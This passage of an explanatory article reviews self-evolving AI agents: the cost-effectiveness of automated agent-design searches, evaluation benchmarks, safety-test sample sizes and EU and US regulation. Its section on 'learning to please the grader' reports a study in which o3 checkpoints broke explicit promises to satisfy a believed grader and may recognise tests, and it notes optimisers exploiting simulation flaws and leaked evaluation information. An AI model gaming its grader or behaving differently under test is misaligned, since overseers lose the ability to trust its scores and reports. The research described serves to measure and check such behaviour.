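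These benchmarks may not suit teams, so Jwalapuram and colleagues wrote a test that should. The model has to work out several investors' profits from long price tables. The automatic designers beat the vote by at most 6.6 points. A team the researchers designed themselves raised GPT-5's score from 57.0% to 96.5%, at a cost of $555 compared with $478 for the vote. In that team, one agent parses the question, others look up prices and do the sums, and ordinary code coordinates them and picks the winner. Although the same people wrote the test and the team, and the team relies partly on ordinary code, the result shows that the automatic methods missed a much better design.

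*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) controlled the search budget more strictly. A single agent and a team of planner, executor and critic evolved their prompts with the same total number of model calls. On 134 simulated household tasks, the single agent solved 101 after evolution, up from 88. The evolved team solved 103, a difference that chance could easily explain, and needed 1.8 times as many calls per task. Evolution had left the planner's and critic's prompts empty. The experiment used one small model with seven billion parameters, which may be too weak to play three roles.

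Pooled results support this. *PACE* (2026) collects 474 comparisons from eight studies between teams and single models that either sampled several answers or had a matched budget. The teams did no better in 352 of them (74%), but many of the comparisons come from the same few studies, so they are not all independent.

Some results also favour teams. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports that, at comparable compute on the MMLU-Pro benchmark, debate between agents beat voting by 1.3 points and a "mixture of agents" beat it by 2.7. The mixture combines different models, so part of its advantage may come from their variety. Neither method required a search. However, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports that teams' advantages on one-shot questions often reverse when agents have to interact with an environment.

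### When a search pays for itself

Searching for an agent design is a one-off expense, so it looks more expensive per question in a test of a few hundred questions than it would over years of use. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, therefore asked how many questions an automatically designed agent must answer before its cost per correct answer falls below that of a hand-written one.

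Let C₀ be the cost of the search, c the cost per question and p the share of correct answers. After n questions, the designed agent has cost C₀ + n · c_new and given n · p_new correct answers. It becomes the cheaper option when

n > C₀ / (c_hand · p_new / p_hand − c_new)

provided the expression in brackets is positive. Take the AFlow search for $44 described earlier, and suppose that the hand-written agent costs 1 cent per question and gets 60% right, while the designed one costs 1.1 cents and gets 70% right. The bracket is then about 0.067 cents, and the search pays for itself after 66,000 questions. If the designed agent costs 1.2 cents, the bracket is negative and the search never pays, despite the gain of ten points.

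In the experiments by El and colleagues, the agents broke even on only two of the four datasets, after about 15,000 questions and with only one of the three search strategies. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 and their designer on GPT-4o. Both models are now old, but a general fall in prices would not change the result, because it would reduce C₀ and the bracketed term by the same proportion.

A search can pay off much sooner if it finds a cheaper workflow. *AutoRAS* (2026) compares two systems with almost the same accuracy on the MMLU benchmark. AFlow cost $2.21 for the search and $0.25 for each run of the finished system on the test, while AgentPrune cost $0.24 and $1.08. AFlow's lower running cost made up for its more expensive search after 2.4 runs of the test, or roughly 360 questions if the test had 153, as the percentages suggest. Both designs came from automatic methods, so the comparison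 doesn't show whether either would repay its cost against a hand-written agent.

For a self-evolving agent, the condition is harder to meet because the agent needs a new search whenever its tasks change. If they change every 10,000 questions, a search that needs 15,000 to break even loses money unless later searches can build on earlier ones and cost less. On the other hand, the only cost of a wrong answer in the formula is the fee for producing it. That is reasonable where answers are easy to check, but in medicine a few extra points of accuracy could be worth far more than the search costs.

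### New questions and new models

Part of the gain from a search carries over to new questions. In the study by El and colleagues, agents designed with the search strategy that gave the best training scores averaged 55.2% on unseen questions across the four datasets, compared with 49.0% for the best hand-written agents. But the scores used to guide the search are too optimistic. On MMLU, the winning agents scored 76.6% on the questions used to select them and 65.8% on new ones, only three points above the hand-written agents.

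Some of this drop is to be expected when an optimiser picks the agent with the highest test score. If 30 agents would each get 70% right in the long run, and each is tested on 128 questions, the best will score about 78% by luck, assuming their errors are independent. An optimiser that adopts it will record an eight-point improvement where there was none. A second test on fresh questions would expose this before the optimiser adopts the agent.

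Moving a design to a new model is a harder test than giving it new questions. Fang and colleagues write that optimised prompts and topologies are often brittle when moved to a different model, though they give no figures. In the financial test, the same expert-designed team beat voting by 0.5 points with GPT-4o, 10 points with GPT-OSS-120B and 39.5 points with GPT-5. GPT-4o kept making errors in looking up prices and calculating, which no division of labour could fix. People designed this team, so the result is weak evidence about designs that an optimiser has fitted closely to one model, which may transfer even less well.

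A direct test of whether workflows transfer between models would be to evolve a workflow with one model and run it with another. Jwalapuram and colleagues had AFlow produce workflows with each model, so their results don't answer this question. If workflows transfer badly, their owners will have to pay for a new search every time they change the model or the task.

### Screens, robots and simulated worlds

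Fang and colleagues note that most optimisers work only with text, and hope for simulated worlds where agents can practise and revise themselves without human help.

Computer-use agents, which operate software through its screen, have made some progress towards this. *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals* (2026) describes MAGE, a system that adapts an agent to an unfamiliar application without human demonstrations. Across five applications, adaptation took an average of 46.6 hours on three H100 chips and cost about $38 in fees for calls to other models. At an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour, the 140 chip-hours would add $350. That is still little compared with collecting examples by hand. An earlier project, OpenCUA, employed 634 annotators over six months, although it gathered about 22,000 tasks for general use.

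Automatic design looks less reliable in physical settings. *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures* (2026) adapted ADAS and AFlow to agents that act in simulated spaces. With the navigation agent SmartWay, the best design ADAS found had a success rate of 0.360, which fell to 0.337 when the researchers reran it. AFlow's best fell from 0.430 to 0.387, and even the lower figure is too high because the agent had access to leaked information about the evaluation. On another task, ADAS found nothing better than its starting point in 20 attempts. Simulation provides plenty of practice, but an optimiser can exploit flaws in the simulation as well as learn the task.

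### A long-term goal?

In August 2025, Fang and colleagues called fully self-evolving agents a long-term goal and described existing methods as practical steps towards it. As of late 2026, several parts of that goal exist. Agents write their own notes and tools, and some can learn a new application from practice. But people still decide what may change and when a search begins and ends. Yu and colleagues, for example, limited EvoAgentX to three rounds. An agent that notices by itself that its tasks have changed, judges whether an update is worth the cost and confirms that it has kept its old skills remains a long-term goal, since none of the systems in these experiments does all three.

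AI has advanced faster at helping to build its successors than at self-evolution. Leading AI companies now have AI models write much of their code and do part of their research. This may produce more capable agents sooner than self-evolution does, but the agent that helps with the research doesn't change. The company trains a separate model and can test it before release, whereas a self-evolving agent changes while people are using it.

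## How can an agent that keeps changing be evaluated and held to account?

An optimiser needs a score, but many tasks have no correct answers from which to compute one. Fang and colleagues describe several substitutes, each of which can mislead the optimiser in a different way.

### Feedback without correct answers

Program tests are usually the most dependable checks. A compiler and a set of test cases show whether code runs and gives the expected output, and a proof assistant does something similar for mathematical proofs. But a test covers only the cases its author thought of. *EvoLink-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose program had to save a log file in a given folder. The program joined the folder's name directly to the file's name, which works only if the folder's name ends in a slash. The agent tested it with a name that did, so the test missed the bug,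 and all three versions it submitted contained it.

Where no program can check the result, developers can train a reward model to score it. A model that scores only final answers will reward faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Scoring every step can catch this, but Fang and colleagues note that the data for training such a model are scarce and noisy, which can make the agent's behaviour unstable.

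Developers can also ask a general-purpose LLM to rate an answer or pick the better of two. Such AI judges sometimes agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, but small changes in their instructions can change the verdict. A judge that reads only the answer can't assess how the agent reached it. An agent used as a judge examines the whole run, including intermediate files. On DevAI, a benchmark for agents that write code, an agent judge came closer to human experts than an ordinary AI judge did. It is less clear how well this works outside programming.

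Finally, a model can set its own tasks. In R-Zero, one copy of a model writes problems matched to another copy's current ability. This provides plenty of practice, but the problems still need reference answers. If the answer the model gives most often is used as the reference, any mistake it makes consistently is marked correct.

### Learning to please the grader

With any of these substitutes, an agent may learn what its grader rewards instead of what its users want. This is hard to detect because the agent behaves the same either way as long as the grader rewards what users want.

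Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what a model believes. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. Both copies then face a programming task in which they must either break an explicit promise or leave the task unfinished. A model that follows the grader should break the promise more often after training on the first set of documents.

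They tried this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of a training run that included no safety training. An earlier version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Averaged over 14 evaluations, later versions also sided more with the grader on harmless questions of programming style. When the documents instead described disagreements between users and the leadership, the models' behaviour changed comparatively little over the run.

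Released models do get safety training, and o3 is now an old model, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. The study also concerns changes to a model's parameters, but an agent that only edits its memory can learn the same lesson in plain words, as the one that gave out refunds did.

This also makes test results harder to interpret. If a model adapts its behaviour to what the grader seems to want, a good safety score may only mean that the model recognised the test. Højmark and colleagues show transcripts of this, but they picked them as illustrations and don't use them to estimate how common it is.

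### When the right answer is disputed or late

Software is a relatively easy field for self-evolution because tests can return a result within seconds. Fang and colleagues write that in medicine and law, a reliable right answer is often missing or disputed. Simulation only partly helps. In AgentCourt, for example, AI lawyers improve by arguing simulated cases and reflecting on them, but an argument that wins a debate may still be legally unsound.

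In finance, an agent may get clear feedback on its predictions, but only after a delay. *FinEvolveBench* (2026) has agents read the news and predict how the shares of 31 industries will respond, and it reveals the outcome only after a set period. If that period is 20 days and the agent updates its memory daily, it will have changed 20 times by the time it learns whether its first prediction was right.

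One way around this is to judge the quality of the agent's work rather than its outcome. *FinEvo-Bench* (Deng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 120 tasks built from real cases in 20 kinds of financial work, such as analysing a borrower's accounts or calculating an insurance payout. Experts wrote a 100-point marking scheme for each kind. An AI judge applies the scheme and tells the agent where it lost points. Agents scored 9 to 19 points higher when they kept their experience than when their memory was reset before each task.

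The judge's scores differed from a financial expert's by only 1.6 points on average. That is good evidence that the judge applies the marking scheme properly, but not that the scheme covers everything a bank would care about. The same judge provided both the feedback and the final scores, so the agents may have partly learned what scores well with that judge. Consistent with this, a list of what they had missed helped agents 4 to 8 points more than a complete reference answer did. Deng and colleagues suggest that the list helps because it identifies exactly what to fix, and both explanations may be true.

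Much of the improvement was also possible without self-evolution. The coding agent Claude Code scored 71.6 with no memory and 86.7 with fixed instructions based on the experts' procedure. It scored 89.5 when it evolved its own notes and skills, and 93.7 when it could store only skills.

### Following one agent over time

Several benchmarks now follow an agent through a sequence of tasks, as Fang and colleagues urged. Besides the two already mentioned, *SEA-Eval* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents one, and *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents another, called EvoPathBench.

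| Benchmark | What the agent goes through | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| SEA-Eval (Jiang and colleagues) | 32 computer tasks, arranged in sequences of five with repeats, variants and interruptions | Success rate and tokens used |
| FinEvo-Bench (Deng and colleagues) | 120 financial tasks in mixed order | Quality, breaches of financial rules, tokens used |
| EvoPathBench (Lin, Liu and colleagues) | 1,800 sequences of five trading episodes | Performance on new episodes after each update |
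| EvoLink-Bench (Chen and colleagues) | Long streams in which later tasks can depend on earlier work | Task scores with memory reset, frozen or evolving |

Only FinEvo-Bench measures anything close to safety. It counts breaches such as inventing data or guaranteeing investment returns. Agents that kept their experience committed 0.12 to 0.44 fewer breaches per task, and Claude Code's average fell from 0.55 to 0.11. Shao and colleagues found the opposite for refusals, probably because AFlow's score didn't include safety, whereas the judge in FinEvo-Bench told agents about their breaches. FinEvo-Bench doesn't test whether agents refuse malicious requests.

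SEA-Eval might reward an unsafe change, because Jiang and colleagues treat a falling number of tokens as the main sign that an agent is learning. On easy tasks, an agent called GenericAgent used an average of 199,000 tokens at the first attempt and 64,000 at the third, and its success rate over the whole sequence was 95%. Such a drop is useful if the agent has found a shorter route, but an agent would also use fewer tokens if it stopped asking for confirmation before a payment. Jiang and colleagues leave safety to future work.

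Their verdicts also depend on whether they use the mean or the median. They label another agent, OpenClaw, a case of "pseudo-evolution" because its consumption barely fell. That is true of the median change per task, which was close to zero, but mean consumption fell by 41% between the first and third attempts.

EvoPathBench gives the most detailed picture of how a capability changes. After each of five updates, Lin, Liu and colleagues freeze a copy of the agent's memory or skills and test it on new episodes. They compare the results with those of an agent that goes through the same sequence without updating. One method, SkillOpt, beat that baseline by 0.76 on episodes similar to those it had learned from, but fell 0.27 below it when conditions changed. Its performance on an earlier skill declined in 20.8% of cases, compared with 23.6% for the baseline, but the declines were larger, so it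 lost more on average. A final average over all tasks would not show these differences. No method reliably revised a rule after the market changed.

EvoLink-Bench measures the effect of keeping old information separately from the effect of learning from it. In the "frozen" condition, agents keep their files and memory but make no explicit learning updates after tasks. With GPT-6.1 Terra as the model, Prime Agent scored 52 on tasks about facts and rules when its memory was reset, 63 when it was frozen and 86 when it could evolve. On tasks that required working code or data analysis, it scored 36, 38 and 37 in the same three conditions. So an agent can get much better at remembering facts and rules without getting better at coding or data analysis.

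However, some of the differences in EvoLink-Bench may be noise. DeepSeek Harness has no learning procedure in this experiment, so its evolving and frozen runs should do equally well. On the practical tasks, it scored 80.6 when "evolving" and 72.9 when frozen, so a gap of almost eight points can appear without any learning. Chen and colleagues did not repeat their runs, and they rightly call their results descriptive.

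### How large must a safety test be?

Testing an update before adoption, as one answer to the objection about checking only in retrospect, works only if the test can detect the damage. Suppose an agent refuses 95% of harmful requests, and each update lowers the true rate by one percentage point. The developers test every new version on 400 harmful requests. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the measured rate, is

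√(0.95 × 0.05 / 400) ≈ 0.011, or 1.1 percentage points.

A comparison of two versions includes the chance error of both, about 1.6 points in total. If the developers reject an update when the measured rate has dropped by more than twice that amount, an update with a true loss of one point has less than a one in ten chance of being rejected. Over twenty such updates, the developers will probably reject one or two, and the agent will still lose 18 or 19 points.

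If the developers instead compare each version with the original, the losses add up until the test detects them, usually within four or five updates. A loss of 20 points would be unmistakable, since the chance error is then only about 2.4 points. To detect a single one-point loss even half the time, they would need about 4,000 requests per version. They would need fewer if they tested both versions on the same requests, but they would have to keep those requests hidden from the optimiser.

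Lin, Liu and colleagues tested checks of this kind, though for trading performance rather than safety. Requiring each update to pass checks for improvement and for lost skills cut the rate of harmful accepted updates from 12.4% to 6.2%. But the share of helpful updates that the agent adopted also fell, from 52.9% to 41.9%, and the checks were no better at predicting results on new episodes. They helped mainly because the agent accepted fewer updates.

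### Do the laws assume that a model stays the same?

Fang and colleagues write that evolving agents undermine laws such as the EU's AI Act and its data protection law, the GDPR, because these laws assume static models and fixed decision logic. The survey cites no provisions, and the claim as stated is wrong about the AI Act.

Article 3 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Under Article 15, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. Article 72 requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, but changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count.

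These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Many agents, including most that write code, will not be classed as high-risk.

A weaker version of the survey's claim is more plausible. The Act allows for planned changes, but a self-evolving agent is useful partly because it finds changes that nobody planned. A provider could perhaps specify the search space and the tests every change must pass, instead of listing the changes, though it is unclear whether that would count as determining the changes in advance.

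Fang and colleagues call for "adaptive licences" but don't explain them. The closest existing thing is probably the "predetermined change control plan" used by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In it, a medical device manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Such a plan would suit a program that reads X-rays and needs retraining for new scanners, but it wouldn't cover an agent that wrote itself a tool for diagnosing a different disease.

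### Who answers for a change nobody approved?

The AI Act places duties on providers, deployers and other parties, never on the AI system. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. But if an agent learns a harmful habit from its users' ratings, it is hard to say who modified it, because the provider built the memory, the deployer chose the setting and the users gave the ratings.

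The EU's new Product Liability Directive is clearer about compensation. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses, so a shop could not use it to recover unjustified refunds.

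Whoever is responsible for the harm, someone has to find out which change caused it. Chen and colleagues compared some agents' stored state before and after each task, which shows when the state changed but not whether the change mattered. Lin, Liu and colleagues reran episodes with the agent's memory or skills switched off. An investigator could rerun episodes with a suspect note switched off, but would need several runs to rule out chance.

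The GDPR doesn't depend on a static model either, because it governs personal data wherever they are stored. Under Article 17, people can in certain cases have their data erased. For a self-evolving agent, deleting the original conversation may not be enough, since the agent may have turned it into a note, a tool or training data. Developers can keep a general lesson that no longer identifies anyone, but they have to delete a note about one customer's illness, and to find such notes they need a record of which conversations they came from. If the information has reached the model's parameters, the developers may have to retrain the model or go back to an earlier version. Earlier versions saved as fallbacks may contain the same data, so the developers have to delete it from those too.
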